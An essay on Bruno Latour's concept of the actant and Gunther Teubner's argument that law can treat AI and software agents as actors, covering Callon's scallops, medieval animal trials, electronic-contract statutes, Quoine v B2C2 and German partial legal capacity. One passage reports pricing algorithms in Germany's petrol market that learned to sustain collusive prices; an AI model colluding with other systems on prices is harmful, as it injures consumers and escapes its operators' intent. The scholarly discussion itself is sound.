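# Latour's actants and the legal status of AI agents

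## What Latour means by an actant and what law means by a person

An actant is anything, human or not, that makes a difference to what others do. The French sociologist Bruno Latour (1947–2022) took the word from the study of stories and used it in actor-network theory, which explains events by tracing the links between people and things without deciding beforehand which of them act. He developed the theory from the early 1980s with colleagues in Paris and Britain, chiefly Michel Callon, Madeleine Akrich and John Law, and they applied it to laboratories, fisheries and machines. In 2006 the German legal theorist Gunther Teubner used Latour's idea to argue that law can treat software agents as actors. A software agent is a program that pursues a task and chooses among options without a person approving each step; AI agents are the current form. How far Teubner's argument reaches depends on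 what calling something an actant implies, which is less than it seems to.

### The door-closer

Latour's best-known example, from *Where Are the Missing Masses?* (1992), is a door. Without one, visitors would have to knock a hole in the wall, and somebody would have to brick it up afterwards. With a hinged door, they only need to push gently. Latour calls this transfer of work "delegation". To measure how much has been delegated to a thing, he suggests imagining what people, or other things, would have to do if it were not there.

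Someone still has to close a hinged door, and visitors forget. A porter can do it, but a porter must be paid and may wander off. The owners can install an automatic door-closer instead, but then visitors have to adapt to it. A strong spring slams the door, and a stranger who follows someone too closely gets a bloody nose. A hydraulic piston is gentler, but it draws the energy for closing from each person's push, which made the door too heavy for Latour's grandmother and small nephews. Latour, following Akrich, calls the behaviour that a device requires of its users "prescription". The "script" is the whole arrangement of roles and expected conduct built into the device. Anyone can write a script out as orders: push hard, keep your distance, don't arrive with your hands full.

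When people disobey scripts, designers respond. Latour's example is a key that Berlin locksmiths made for tenants who forgot to lock the front door behind them. The key has a bit at each end. After unlocking the door, the tenant cannot pull the key back out. To free it, the tenant has to push it through the lock and turn it again from the other side, which locks the door. A notice could only be a request, but the lock makes locking the door necessary. Even so, a tenant could turn the key while the door was still open, and the protruding bolt would then keep the door from shutting.

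The "missing masses" of the title are a joking reference to cosmology, where the visible matter in the universe adds up to less than physicists expect. Latour thought sociologists faced a similar shortfall, because social ties and moral rules don't fully explain why people behave as well as they do. He attributed the rest to objects such as seat belts, locks and door-closers.

### From stories to scallops

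Latour took the word "actant" from the Lithuanian linguist Algirdas Julien Greimas, whose theory of narrative, published in the 1960s, separated the roles in a plot from the characters who fill them. The roles include a seeker, someone who sends the seeker out, and others who help or hinder. A horse or a magic ring can fill the helper's role as well as a friend can. Latour kept the idea that any kind of thing can fill a role. In a 1996 passage reproduced in Petrina's *Bruno Latour and STS* (2019), he explained that he also kept the practice of letting a text define its own author and readers. Devices have built-in users in the same way. The hydraulic door-closer's built-in user is an able-bodied adult carrying nothing, but the person who actually uses the door may not fit that description.

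Callon (1986) had already applied the idea in *Some elements of a sociology of translation*, which follows three marine biologists who tried in the 1970s to save the scallops of St Brieuc Bay in Brittany from overfishing. In Japan they had seen scallop larvae attach to submerged collectors and grow there, safe from predators, and they wanted to know whether the Breton species would do the same. They first framed the problem so that the fishermen seemed to need the answer for their future income, other scientists for knowledge, and the scallops for survival. They then hung netted bags in the bay to protect the larvae from starfish and currents, and kept changing the depth and the material until some larvae attached. They counted the larvae, plotted the numbers as curves, and used the graphs to speak for all the scallops in the bay at a meeting in Brest in 1974. They also spoke for the fishermen,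 whose delegates had agreed to the plan.

Callon calls this process translation. Some parties define what the others are and want, tie them into an arrangement, and end up speaking for them. The arrangement failed when the collectors stayed almost empty in later years and the fishermen dredged up the protected stock one Christmas Eve. Callon describes both events as dissidence.

In a note to this study, Callon equates "actor" with the semioticians' "actant". By 1992 the two words had different meanings. *A Summary of a Convenient Vocabulary* (Akrich and Latour, 1992) is a glossary for the volume that contains the door-closer chapter. In a note in the same volume, Latour defines an actant as "anything that acts" and an actor as "what is made the source of an action".

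That second definition matters a good deal for law. The old hospital in Beaune, the town where Latour was born, has a sixteenth-century roasting machine with a little mechanical man who appears to turn the spit. It is actually turned by a heavy stone on a cord, which a cook winds up. Stone, cord and cook are all actants, but to the children watching, the little man is the actor. Latour calls this ascription, which means crediting an effect to one part of a set-up, and he treats it as a separate decision made after identifying what contributed. Legal responsibility is ascription in this sense. A court picks one of the many people and things that helped bring about a loss to answer for it, and knowing all the actants does not settle which one to pick.

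### One vocabulary for people and things

Callon calls the rule behind both studies generalised symmetry. The observer may choose any vocabulary but must use the same one for the social and technical sides of a story, so an observer who writes that fishermen "negotiate" must also write that larvae do.

This rule of description does not imply that larvae have wishes, as Callon makes clear in two notes. The scallops' conduct may come from their genes or from a divine plan; the analysis concerns only how the people involved interpret it. Likewise, wrecking an experiment does not mean that currents have motives. Nor does the rule give non-humans rights, since it governs only how a sociologist writes. Latour's prose does make the rule easy to misread. When the door-closer in Paris broke down, someone pinned up a notice that it was "on strike", and Latour defends the notice as accurate and asks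 whether such machines do not deserve consideration. He also proposed a "parliament of things", in which people would speak for non-humans. A reader can accept the rule without accepting these further ideas.

An invented case makes the method easier to judge. A dental practice uses about one ink cartridge a month. Its manager tells an AI purchasing agent to keep ink in stock and lets it spend up to €500 an order without asking. The software's maker has set it to prefer the lowest unit price. A supplier's website offers single cartridges at €20 and packs of forty at €12 each, with no returns. The software buys a pack for €480, which is more than three years' supply, and much of the ink will dry out.

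Latour's test is to imagine the software gone. A receptionist would then have to look in the cupboard, compare prices, place the order and get a signature for anything large. The manager delegated the comparing and ordering to the software, and the signature to a spending limit. The maker's engineers delegated deciding what counts as a good buy to a default setting. The supplier delegated its haggling to a price table. Nobody delegated the look in the cupboard, which is no longer done.

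The next step is to write out the scripts. The limit amounts to "below €500, no human needs to see this", the default to "cheaper per piece is better", and the supplier's terms to "decide now, for good".

The next step is to find where the course of action changed by altering one element at a time. With a limit of €100, the order would have needed the manager's approval. With a default that favoured the smallest sufficient order, the software would have bought a cartridge or two. Without the bulk offer, there would have been no pack to buy. The software's own contribution was choosing the pack, a choice no person made or saw. That makes it an actant on Latour's definition, but the spending limit and the price table are actants too. The method produces a good list of places to look but doesn't rank them, so the practice needs some other rule to determine who pays for the ink.

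*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) cites a real mistake that was just as ordinary, in which a newspaper columnist's OpenAI agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs.

### When the agents deal with each other

In the ink case, people stand at both ends of the chain. Campedelli (2025), in *A Criminology of Machines*, applies actor-network theory to AI agents that interact with no person in between. Criminologists have mostly studied AI as a tool for predicting or committing crimes. Campedelli thinks this misses harm that arises from the interaction between agents, and cites pricing algorithms in Germany's petrol market that learned to sustain collusive prices without explicit human intent to collude.

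Campedelli takes three ideas from actor-network theory. Symmetry means that criminologists should explain a harmful outcome by the whole network, not only by what a programmer intended. Mediation means that a device reshapes the intentions that pass through it. Translation is the process by which agents adjust to one another's outputs until a stable pattern forms, and Campedelli argues that this pattern can become very different from anything people would do.

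This is a fair use of Latour. Actor-network theory supports including AI agents in criminology, but it doesn't distinguish them from hinges and door-closers, which are also actants. Campedelli therefore adds a stricter test from the philosophy of information, which treats agency as a matter of degree and measures it by interactivity, autonomy and adaptability. He then divides AI agency into a computational side (planning and deciding without constant instruction), a social side (changing the relationships around it) and a legal side (its possible status as a bearer of rights and duties). He insists that the social side requires no consciousness or intent, and notes that AI currently has no legal personhood.

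### The quarrel of 1992

In *Epistemological chicken* (1992), the sociologists Harry Collins and Steven Yearley criticized both the scallop and the door-closer examples, and thought the whole approach was a step backwards. Sociologists of science had spent two decades showing that scientific beliefs could be explained by what scientists do and argue about, without taking the scientists' word for how nature is. If scallops count as participants, someone has to report what they did, and marine biologists are the people qualified to do that. Authority then returns to the technical experts, and the sociologist only repeats what they say. The other complaint is that people mean something by what they do, and a vocabulary that fits fishermen and scallops equally well has no place for intention.

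In *Don't throw the Baby out with the Bath school!*, Callon and Latour (1992) say they are accused of returning to naturalism and technical determinism, the views that nature determines what people believe and machines determine how they live. They reply that their critics recognize only two sources of explanation, nature and society, and so mistake any move away from society for surrender to nature. Actor-network theory treats nature and society as results that need explaining. The biologists at Brest had no standing to speak for the scallops until they had nets, counts and the assent of colleagues, and they began to lose it when the nets came up empty. An observer who records this is studying the biologists' authority without relying on it.

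On the matter of authority I find no easy winner, because the answer depends on the case.

 

The reply is convincing for the scallops, since the failure was public and sceptical colleagues were present. The ink order is a harder case, because someone would have to rerun the software under other settings to learn whether another default would have changed it, and often only the maker can do that. Collins had warned about what-if comparisons of this kind. Latour concedes in a note that they carry dangers, but answers that in practice scripts are explicit in manuals, training sessions and designers' plans. This is true of a door-closer but less so of an AI agent, whose choices nobody can infer simply by reading its instructions.

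The critics have the stronger argument about intention, and Callon's own account supports their case. He explains the Christmas Eve raid by saying that the fishermen could not resist a miraculous catch, but he explains the empty collectors by water temperature, currents and predators. He calls both events "dissidence", although only the fishermen could have kept a promise. Law constantly relies on that difference, for instance to separate fraud from an honest mistake.

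### Persons, agents and fault

A legal person is an entity to which the law assigns rights and duties of its own. Legal rules give this status to human beings, companies, associations, towns and states. The status does not depend on having a mind. Companies have it without having minds, and most legal systems treat chimpanzees as property even though they have minds.

Legal capacity is the ability to hold rights and duties, or to perform acts that the law recognises. A newborn child has only the first kind, so it can own a house but cannot sell it. A company has both, though it can act only through people who sign for it. A legislature or court may also grant capacity for certain functions only, an option that German lawyers have discussed for software. An actant without any legal capacity can change the course of events but cannot owe anyone money.

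"Agent" is the word most likely to mislead, because law and AI define it differently. Desai and Riedl compare two definitions. In the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a 2006 summary of American common law, an agent is a person who, by mutual consent, acts under the control of another person, the principal, and can change the principal's legal position towards third parties. For example, when a purchasing clerk signs an order, the employer owes the price. In Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook, a rational agent is anything that picks the action expected to score best on its performance measure, given what it has perceived and what it already knows. This definition requires no principal, consent or third party, so a chess program meets it. The legal definition, in turn, doesn't require judgement, so a clerk who orders exactly what the boss dictates is still an agent in law.

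Unlike some writers, Desai and Riedl do not try to close the gap by treating software agents as human ones. They use agency law to identify harms and engineering to prevent them, for example through interfaces that restrict what a program can request from a seller's system. They also want developers to train software agents to be loyal to the principal, a duty they find in agency law but not in computer science.

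Under the ordinary rule of liability for fault, a person pays for damage they cause intentionally or negligently, and negligence means taking less care than a reasonable person would have taken in the same position. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal applied this rule to Air Canada, whose chatbot had promised a passenger a discount that the airline did not want to give. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate.

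The ink order has no such culprit if the spending limit was sensible, the default suited most customers and the bulk offer was honest. The practice then bears its own loss, which seems tolerable because it chose to use the software. But if the loss fell on an outsider, that person would have no one to sue. Lawyers call this a responsibility gap, in which harm is caused through software but no person is liable because everyone involved acted properly.

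## From the rats of Autun to electronic contracts: Teubner's argument of 2006

One way to close a responsibility gap is to hold the software itself responsible for the harm. The idea has precedents in European courts, which once summoned animals and gave them lawyers. Teubner gave his 2006 argument as a lecture near Florence the following January. The lecture, *Rights of Non-humans?* (Teubner, 2007), opens with one of these cases, from 1522 at Autun in Burgundy, where the church court tried rats for eating and wantonly destroying the barley crop. The bishop's vicar summoned the rats for a fixed day and appointed a local lawyer, Barthélemy Chassenée, to defend them. Chassenée cited Virgil, Aristotle, the rule in Exodus about an ox that gores someone to death, and saints who had cursed slugs and eels. But the rats won by default on procedural grounds, because the court could not decide how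 much time they should have to appear and adjourned indefinitely.

The story may not be true. Teubner abridges a modern retelling that draws partly on the American scholar E. P. Evans, who introduces the story with "It is said" in a passage reproduced in First Things' *Crime Rats*. The opinion on animal trials that Chassenée printed in 1531 concerns beetles in vineyards. In *Les insectes et le droit canonique*, the legal historian Cyrille Dounot says this opinion is surely fictitious, though its procedural details match real cases. Other claims by Evans also need checking. He lists a pig burned near Paris in 1266 as a convict, but Frank's *The Pig That Was Not Convicted of Homicide* finds nothing in the original records to suggest a trial.

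Church courts did try pests, however, and Dounot describes the procedure. A village or parish sued at its own expense. Someone read the summons aloud in the fields or vineyards, and on the appointed day the judge ordered the insects to leave for some deserted place within three days. If they left, the villagers held a thanksgiving. If they stayed, the case continued with a lawyer for each side and ended with a curse on the insects. According to Couchot (2023), in *Les procès d'animaux au Moyen-Âge*, the pests' representatives argued that God had given pests, too, a right to eat. Some jurists of the time objected to the trials, holding, after Thomas Aquinas, that cursing an irrational creature was blasphemous if one cursed it as God's creature, and pointless otherwise.

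### Why treat a thing as a partner?

Teubner asks why societies personify non-humans, that is, why they attribute acts to a thing and deal with it as a partner. Economists have answered that a company that can contract in its own name saves its members and customers many separate contracts. Lawyers point out that a church or a state outlives the people in it. Teubner accepts these answers but stresses that personification also helps people cope with uncertainty when they need to deal with a thing but may have no idea how it works inside.

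Suppose a stationery supplier receives an enquiry from a customer's purchasing software. The sales manager cannot see the code. On Teubner's account, she can make three presumptions. She can treat the software as a black box, watching how it responds when she changes the price instead of wondering what is inside. She can presume double contingency, the American sociologist Talcott Parsons's term for a situation in which each side's choice depends on the other's. The software may be holding out for a discount because sellers usually give one, so she considers holding out as well. And she can presume addressability, meaning that the software can take in a message and answer it, so she writes to it that the offer ends on Friday.

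At first she had to work out which inputs cause the program to buy. Now she has to work out how it will react if she refuses, as she would with any buyer. She knows no more about the program's workings than before, but she can act and learn from its reactions. Teubner calls the presumptions fictions, and his argument does not need them to be true. He notes a similar idea in the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the strategy of predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent. Teubner is less interested in prediction than in what the person facing the thing can do next.

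The insect trials fit this account rather well. Villagers did not know why the beetles had come or what would drive them out. They could act by issuing a summons, then watch for a reaction within the three-day deadline. *The Legal Person and Its Other* describes a practice that fits less well. Ancient Greek courts tried stones and iron bars for accidentally killing someone, in order to appease the victim's avenging spirit, although there was no uncertainty about how these objects would behave. The same article reports the historian Peter Dinzelbacher's suggestion that the animal trials helped church and state assert their authority over every part of life. Coping with uncertainty is therefore one reason among others to personify things, and Teubner himself says that it works only under certain conditions.

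### Actors without minds

Teubner builds on Niklas Luhmann (1927–1998), a German sociologist who held that society consists of communications, not people. Langford (2025), in *Between social science and cognitive science*, traces this theory to two neurobiologists, Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela. Luhmann took from them the idea of a system that keeps reproducing itself through its own operations and produces its own information instead of receiving it from outside. For Luhmann and Teubner, law is such a system. Outside events can disturb it, but lawyers can deal with those events only in legal terms, such as "person".

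On this view a company is a series of messages. It becomes an actor when some of those messages describe the company itself and people attribute decisions to the company so described. For instance, board minutes record that "the company" will sell a factory, and the unions, the newspapers and eventually a judge all treat the sale as the company's act. Whether the company is an actor depends on how the surrounding system treats it. Teubner says that international politics makes states into actors in the same way, and that markets do this for firms.

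Luhmann nevertheless counted only human beings and social systems, such as companies and states, as actors. In his view, computers manipulate symbols but do not form meaning. Teubner sees no compelling reason for this limit, and on Luhmann's own premises he seems to be right. If attribution creates actors, lacking a mind cannot disqualify a program when it does not disqualify a company. Teubner admits that the two still differ. A company consists of people's communications, so someone can ask what it meant and get an answer from a person who understands the question. With software, there is no assurance that anyone who understands the question will answer.

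He therefore turns to Latour for a lower threshold. In *Politics of Nature*, published in English in 2004, an actant has to show "recalcitrance", meaning that it resists and that existing knowledge does not settle what it will do. This is more demanding than the test the door-closer met, since a working door-closer makes a difference to what others do but is not recalcitrant. Teubner's example is Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Its opponents could respond to its moves without deciding whether the moves were free or determined. Teubner argues that contracts can work in the same way. A buyer who knows what to ask a machine, and how to answer what it asks, can do business with it.

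Recalcitrance is still too broad a criterion for this purpose, since an unexplained disease is recalcitrant but nobody can bargain with it. Latour seems to recommend treating all kinds of natural objects as actants, but Teubner thinks that successful interaction is possible only with adaptable software agents and domesticated animals. These can at least handle what he calls "proto-meaning", as when a dog responds to its name or a purchasing program responds to a price.

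### What people add

For anything more demanding than a simple exchange, Teubner adopts Latour's idea of the hybrid, an association of people and non-humans. The non-human contributes its unpredictable behaviour, and the people contribute the ability to explain, negotiate and sign. Examples are an environmental group that speaks for a forest and a firm working with its trading software.

Teubner anticipates the objection that if people do all the talking, the real actors are still human. He replies that the non-human members influence the human ones so strongly that the association develops preferences and interests its human members would not have had on their own. The people then act for the association rather than for themselves, much as managers act for a company. Managers sometimes abuse that position, so company law imposes duties on directors and limits their powers. Teubner expects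 hybrids to need similar rules.

The comparison with companies is only partly convincing. A company has a register entry, a board and a procedure for making decisions, so an outsider can find out who belongs to it and who may speak for it. A hybrid of a firm and its software has no such clear boundary. Teubner does not say in 2006 whether the software's maker and the provider of its data also belong to the hybrid, which matters a good deal when somebody has to pay for its mistakes.

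Teubner is more careful about whether people and software really communicate. For Luhmann, communication requires someone to take an event as an utterance, find information in it and understand it. Teubner compares talking to a machine with prayer, in which the believer treats God as a partner and the conversation continues whatever God's "reality status". Software's output can meet Luhmann's conditions in the same one-sided way, because the person reads it as an answer and acts on it. Teubner concludes that a genuine social system can arise between the two, even though only one of them has a mind.

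### One parliament or many

Latour proposed his own way of deciding which non-humans should count. His "parliament of things", from *We Have Never Been Modern* (1991), would seat scientists speaking for the ozone hole next to delegates for the chemical industry, its workers and the voters. *Politics of Nature* turns this image into a two-stage procedure. Spokespeople first present new candidates, and everyone concerned debates them openly. A formal decision then admits some candidates and rejects those that cannot coexist peacefully with the existing members.

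One of Latour's examples is the prion, the protein behind mad cow disease. Researchers, farmers, butchers and officials had to work out whether it existed and whom it affected before they could decide what to do about it. Keeping these two stages apart stops anyone from dismissing something as unreal merely because admitting it would be inconvenient.

Teubner likes the two stages but doubts that any single assembly could run them for all of society. Politics, law, science and the economy each have their own way of proposing new actors and their own test for accepting them. The test in a market concerns preferences, which a program can state, while the test in law concerns interests that deserve protection. Teubner expects software agents to be accepted as actors in some markets and perhaps in court, but probably not in politics, and still less in morality or religion.

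Teubner has good evidence that existing actors are recognised as actors in some parts of society but not in others. Social movements can bring down governments without being legal persons. Early in the twentieth century, labour unions were already powerful but lacked the legal personality that the companies they bargained with had. Many economists regard a firm as a bundle of contracts between individuals, yet courts grant firms constitutional rights.

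More recent examples involve machines. The Air Canada passenger dealt with the chatbot as a partner, but the tribunal treated it as part of a website. In 2017 Saudi Arabia announced that it had granted citizenship to Sophia, a humanoid robot from a Hong Kong company. *Rights for Robots* (Gellers, 2021) quotes critics who called this marketing. It made Sophia a celebrity, but that is very different from being able to own property or be sued.

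This part of Teubner's argument has held up best, and it also limits the rest. If each institution applies its own test, then showing that people treat software as a partner does not show that courts should. Lawyers also need a legal reason. Teubner points out that they do not have to choose between treating software as a full person and treating it as a mere thing, because law already distinguishes interests from rights, partial rights from full ones, and limited from full capacity to act.

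### Two programs make a contract

Teubner thinks the change had already begun in contract law. Traditional doctrine required a meeting of minds, and lawyers had trouble finding one between a passenger and a streetcar's ticket machine. Some German scholars proposed the "de facto contract", under which entering into a standard transaction was enough. In 1958 a critic called this the nuclear bomb of legal thought. Most German lawyers now reach the same result less conspicuously, by reasoning that even without a valid contract, the passenger has gained a ride and must pay what it is worth.

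American law was more direct. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act is a 1999 model statute that states can adopt as law. Every state except New York has done so, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Section 14 of the act allows the "electronic agents" of two parties to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions", as the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14* puts it. A second rule covers a person who deals with a program, for example by clicking a button on a website, and a third leaves the contract's terms to ordinary law.

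The drafters give the example of a carmaker whose computer detects low stocks and sends an order, which the supplier's computer confirms and ships. Nobody at either company intended that particular sale, but the drafters say the necessary intention comes from programming the machine and putting it to use.

Suppose that the dental practice is in Massachusetts and that a selling program accepted its order for forty ink cartridges. The practice is bound by a contract even though nobody looked at the order. Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, and the drafters explain that this includes acts done through a program, so the order is the practice's own. Section 10 lets an individual undo a mistake, such as typing 1,000 instead of 100, if the other side's program gave no chance to correct it. The individual must report the mistake promptly, return the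 goods and have had no benefit from them. But this protects people who make mistakes when dealing with programs, and here the practice's own program selected the pack. The practice therefore has to rely on its contract and the ordinary law of mistake, which may not help a buyer who merely got a poor bargain.

Section 14 does not settle what kind of thing the program is. Teubner sees a dilemma. Either electronic agents are as capable of intention as companies are, or they are incapable of it because they cannot process meaning apart from their instructions. This matters if, for example, a seller describes refilled cartridges as new and a program buys them. Fraud normally requires that the victim believed the lie, but no person read the description, which leaves the question of whether the program believed it. Similarly, an employer can sometimes disown a clerk's order if the clerk exceeded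 their authority and the seller knew it. Whether the same rule applies to a program depends on whether the law of agency covers software at all.

Teubner suggests reading these rules as legal recognition of actants, and a sale between two AI programs as communication between them. The drafters, however, called an electronic agent a tool with no will of its own, and explained that section 9 keeps lawyers from attributing an order to the machine instead of the person using it. Their definition of "person" lists individuals, companies, trusts and public bodies, but not programs. On this point the statute is better evidence for Teubner's opponents, because it makes contracts between programs binding without giving either program legal status. Teubner says the law will have to decide whether the programs act as agents or something similar, but he does not claim that they are parties to the contract.

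His argument is stronger for software that learns. The drafters' theory of intention assumes that someone set the parameters within which the program acts. But a program that revises its own instructions may place an order that nobody anticipated when setting it up, and it is then hard to argue that the intention came from programming it. The drafters wrote in 1999 that programs might come to act "autonomously, and not just automatically" during the useful life of the Act, and they left it to the courts to adapt the definition. AI agents that compare offers and choose among them now act autonomously in this sense.

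### Rivers as a precedent

Teubner's other evidence for new legal actors came from environmental law. In 1972 the American lawyer Christopher Stone had asked whether trees should have standing, meaning the right to have a case heard in court, and Teubner answers that they do. This was not yet true of actual trees in 2006, but legislators soon went further. *The Legal Person and Its Other* describes Ecuador's constitution of 2008, which gives nature the right to respect for its existence and to restoration, and a Bolivian law of 2010 with a similar aim. Gellers counts nearly a hundred local rights-of-nature measures adopted or pending in the United States since 2006, and uses such laws to ask whether some robots might also qualify for rights.

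The Whanganui River in New Zealand is probably the best-known case. In 2011 the government and a Māori tribe reached a first agreement, which led to an Act of 2017 that makes the whole river, from the mountains to the sea, a legal person called Te Awa Tupua. Two people have the task of acting in the river's name and looking after its health and well-being. The government nominates one, and the tribes with interests in the river nominate the other. The local tribes already regarded the river as a living whole, so Parliament gave legal form to an existing personification.

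Spain followed in 2022 with a law on the Mar Menor, a saltwater lagoon on the Murcian coast that fertiliser from nearby farms had badly polluted. The law gives the lagoon and its basin the right to exist and to be protected, conserved and restored. Committees of officials, residents and scientists represent it, but anyone may go to court on its behalf. The Constitutional Court upheld the law in 2024.

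As precedents for software, these cases show that a legislature can make a legal person out of something that has no mind and cannot speak. They also look much like Teubner's hybrids, since people speak for the nonhuman. They go beyond his theory in one respect. Unlike adaptable software or a domesticated animal, a river does not have to respond to anyone, because its representatives do so for it.

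Teubner himself warns against extending the analogy to the purpose of the status. He describes animal rights as defensive, because they bring animals into human society in order to protect them from it. The same reasoning covers the river and the lagoon. Giving software agents legal personality, by contrast, creates "aggressive new action centers" in the economy, and society has to defend itself against them. His example is the trading programs whose automatic reactions had threatened to crash the financial markets. He ends by asking whether people can regain control of the transactions that such programs carry out.

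The difference is clearest in the representative's job. A guardian of the Whanganui can ask what is good for the river, and may have to oppose a farmer, a power company or the government to secure it. Firms don't deploy purchasing programs for the programs' own good, so a program's representative would have to ask what the program is for, and would in practice end up speaking for the firm that runs it.

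## Contracts made by software: partial legal capacity in German law

Courts have since dealt with trading programs of the kind that worried Teubner. On 19 April 2017, a program run by the English trading firm B2C2 sold about 309 units of the cryptocurrency ether for 3,092 bitcoin in thirteen trades, at about 250 times the market rate of roughly 0.04 bitcoin per unit. Nobody on either side knew beforehand that the trades would take place.

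In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal traced the price of 10 bitcoin per ether to a slip during a password change. Six days before the trades, Quoine, the company that ran the exchange, had changed some passwords but forgotten to adjust the program that placed its own buy and sell orders. That program had kept the market supplied, and without it the list of open orders slowly emptied. The exchange's software calculated from the thin list that two customers trading with borrowed ether might not be able to repay, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price on offer. By then the best offer came from B2C2's program, which normally worked out a price from other people's orders. Its designer, Maxime Boonen, had set the 10 bitcoin price as a fallback for times when there were too few orders.

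Quoine cancelled the trades the next day. B2C2 sued, relying on a clause in the exchange's terms that made completed orders irreversible. Quoine replied that the two customers had bought by mistake. In Singapore, one side's mistake about the price can undo a contract only if the other side knew of it, or should have known and took unfair advantage. B2C2 had left the selling to a program, so the court had to decide whose knowledge counted.

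Quoine wanted the judges to ask what the parties would have known and agreed if they had met on a trading floor. The majority refused, because the parties had chosen to trade by algorithm and had not reserved the right to check the terms before each trade. B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning the same input always produced the same output, and it could do only what its programmer, Boonen, had set it to do. The majority therefore examined Boonen's state of mind from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place.

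Commentators had objected that no programmer can know of a mistake that has not happened. The court answered that foreseeing the type of mistake is enough. It asked whether Boonen knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken buyer would accept the price, and whether he meant to exploit such a mistake. He had lowered the fallback from "a very high number" to 50 and then to 10, and had chosen it mainly to keep the program running. The trial judge found this opportunistic but not sinister. The contracts were valid, and Quoine had broken its agreement with B2C2 by cancelling them.

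This reasoning works if a programmer's intentions explain what the program did. German lawyers have argued at length about what should happen when those intentions do not explain it.

### A seat for "Mr. Noch unbekannt"

In German law, a contract consists of two matching declarations of intent, an offer and an acceptance. The prevailing view is that a declaration produced by a computer is its user's own. The leading case began in September 2009, when a man used an airline's website to book flights for two from Dresden to Larnaca in Cyprus. He had not decided who would come with him, so he typed "noch unbekannt" ("still unknown") into both name fields for the second passenger, although the form ruled out later name changes. The system confirmed a seat for "Mr. Noch unbekannt" and collected €365.42. When he phoned with the real name, the airline refused to add it, so he flew alone and sued.

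The Federal Court of Justice held in *Flugticketbuchung unter Einsatz elektronischer Kommunikationsmittel* (2012) that the person or company using a computer system makes the declaration, not the system. The declaration's meaning depends on how a human recipient could fairly understand it, not on how the system would process it. A human at the airline would have seen that the customer wanted to name his companion later. But the form had ruled this out, so the customer could not take an automatic confirmation as consent to it. The two sides had therefore never agreed on the second seat. The airline had to refund €182.71, but it owed no compensation for refusing to carry the companion.

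The rule works for a booking form that repeats what people type into it, because the people at both ends supply all the content. But when software selects the goods and negotiates the price, there may be no human thought behind the terms for a recipient to interpret.

### Legal capacity in stages

Some German scholars would therefore give software just enough legal capacity to make the declaration itself. Partial legal capacity, or *Teilrechtsfähigkeit*, already exists in German law. *Legal Subjects and Partial Legal Subjects in Electronic Commerce* (Gruber, 2014) starts from the jurist Eugen Ehrlich, who wrote in 1909 that legal capacity had developed over a thousand years and still showed traces of each intermediate stage. An unborn child, for instance, can inherit from a relative who dies before the birth, and the law protects it against injury in the womb. It acquires the rest of its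 legal capacity at birth.

The Federal Court of Justice has also recognised limited forms of capacity in partnerships and associations of flat owners, so an association can hire a roofer in its own name. Gruber points out that partnerships had long done business under their own identity before the law recognised their capacity.

Gruber approaches software through a 2009 decision of the Federal Court of Justice. A woman had used her husband's eBay account to advertise a "Cartier style" necklace, with a minimum bid of €30. The court treated the husband as if he had placed the advertisement himself, because he had kept his login details in a desk that she could open. In Gruber's view, the court had in effect made the account part of the husband's legal person. He expects that if courts apply the same method to programs that act independently, by giving their users ever wider duties of care,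 they will end up demanding more than people can manage. His alternative is to give the program partial legal capacity.

Jan-Erik Schirmer had proposed something similar for robots in a 2016 article, *Rechtsfähige Roboter?*. Forster and Rieder (2021), in *Roboter als Rechtssubjekte*, attribute the whole debate to machines that can learn and so change their own rules of behaviour. Linardatos (2021) uses Latour's word "actant" in the title of a book on German private law, *Autonome und vernetzte Aktanten im Zivilrecht*. He asks whether electronic agents should have legal capacity, and considers going as far as an e-person, a full legal person made of software.

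### When software decides for itself

In *Digital Personhood?*, Teubner (2018) uses "actant" more narrowly than he did in 2006. The word there refers to a single software agent with "limited legal subjectivity", which can make contracts for other people but not for itself. He proposes separate solutions for hybrids and for crowds of interconnected algorithms.

Teubner (2019), in *Digitale Rechtssubjekte?*, sets the threshold for this status at decisions under uncertainty. A program acts autonomously in the legal sense if it has to choose between alternatives, does so by optimising several criteria, and behaves in ways that a programmer can neither predict nor explain afterwards, but can only correct after the event. He does not require intelligence, empathy, self-awareness or even the ability to learn by itself. If the aim is to compensate people for losses, he sees no reason to wait until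 only the programs themselves can correct their behaviour.

The dental practice's purchasing software would probably fail this test. It chose by unit price alone, so its maker could have predicted the result. It is an actant in Latour's sense but not autonomous in Teubner's. A program that weighed price against shelf life and past consumption, using a model that its maker could not interpret, would be more likely to pass.

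Neither the Singapore judges nor Teubner's summary applied these conditions to B2C2's program, but the judgment describes the program in enough detail to try applying them. The program picked one price out of many possible ones, so it arguably chose between alternatives. It also seems to have balanced several criteria, because it passed its figures through chains of pricing strategies, twelve of them in the first layer, and later strategies could worsen the price that the first one had produced. But the program was neither inexplicable nor unpredictable. The court could say exactly where the price of 10 bitcoin came from, and Boonen knew that the program would ask for it if the list of orders became empty. The market surprised him because he had not thought about what might lead someone to buy at that price. Under Teubner's conditions, the program was therefore a tool.

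However, a deterministic program can still be unpredictable. A large neural network with fixed settings and no random element gives the same output for the same input, yet its makers often cannot predict that output. A court following *Quoine* would have to examine the mind of a programmer who did not know what the program would offer. Teubner's conditions are meant for this situation.

If the software's legal position depends on how well its makers understand it, a seller cannot tell what that position is. Two purchasing programs might send identical orders, one as an agent and the other as a tool, and a court would need expert evidence to tell them apart.

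### Signing and performing for someone else

Teubner proposes two functions in contract law for software that meets the conditions. One is to act as an agent. The software makes the offer or acceptance itself, but in the principal's name, so only the principal becomes a party to the contract. He calls the prevailing view an untenable fiction because it attributes to the principal a decision that the principal neither made nor controlled. Some defenders of that view argue that human dignity and free will rule out any legal status for software. Teubner replies that if delegating decisions to software violated the constitution, the state would have to ban it rather than allow it and pretend that no delegation had happened.

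An obvious difficulty is that people who make a declaration are supposed to be aware that it has legal effect. Teubner answers that German courts no longer look for actual awareness. In the textbook example, a visitor to a wine auction waves to a friend, and the auctioneer takes the wave for a bid. Under the Federal Court of Justice's approach, the wave can count as a bid if others may understand it that way and the visitor should have realised this. Teubner thinks software can contain knowledge of such conventions.

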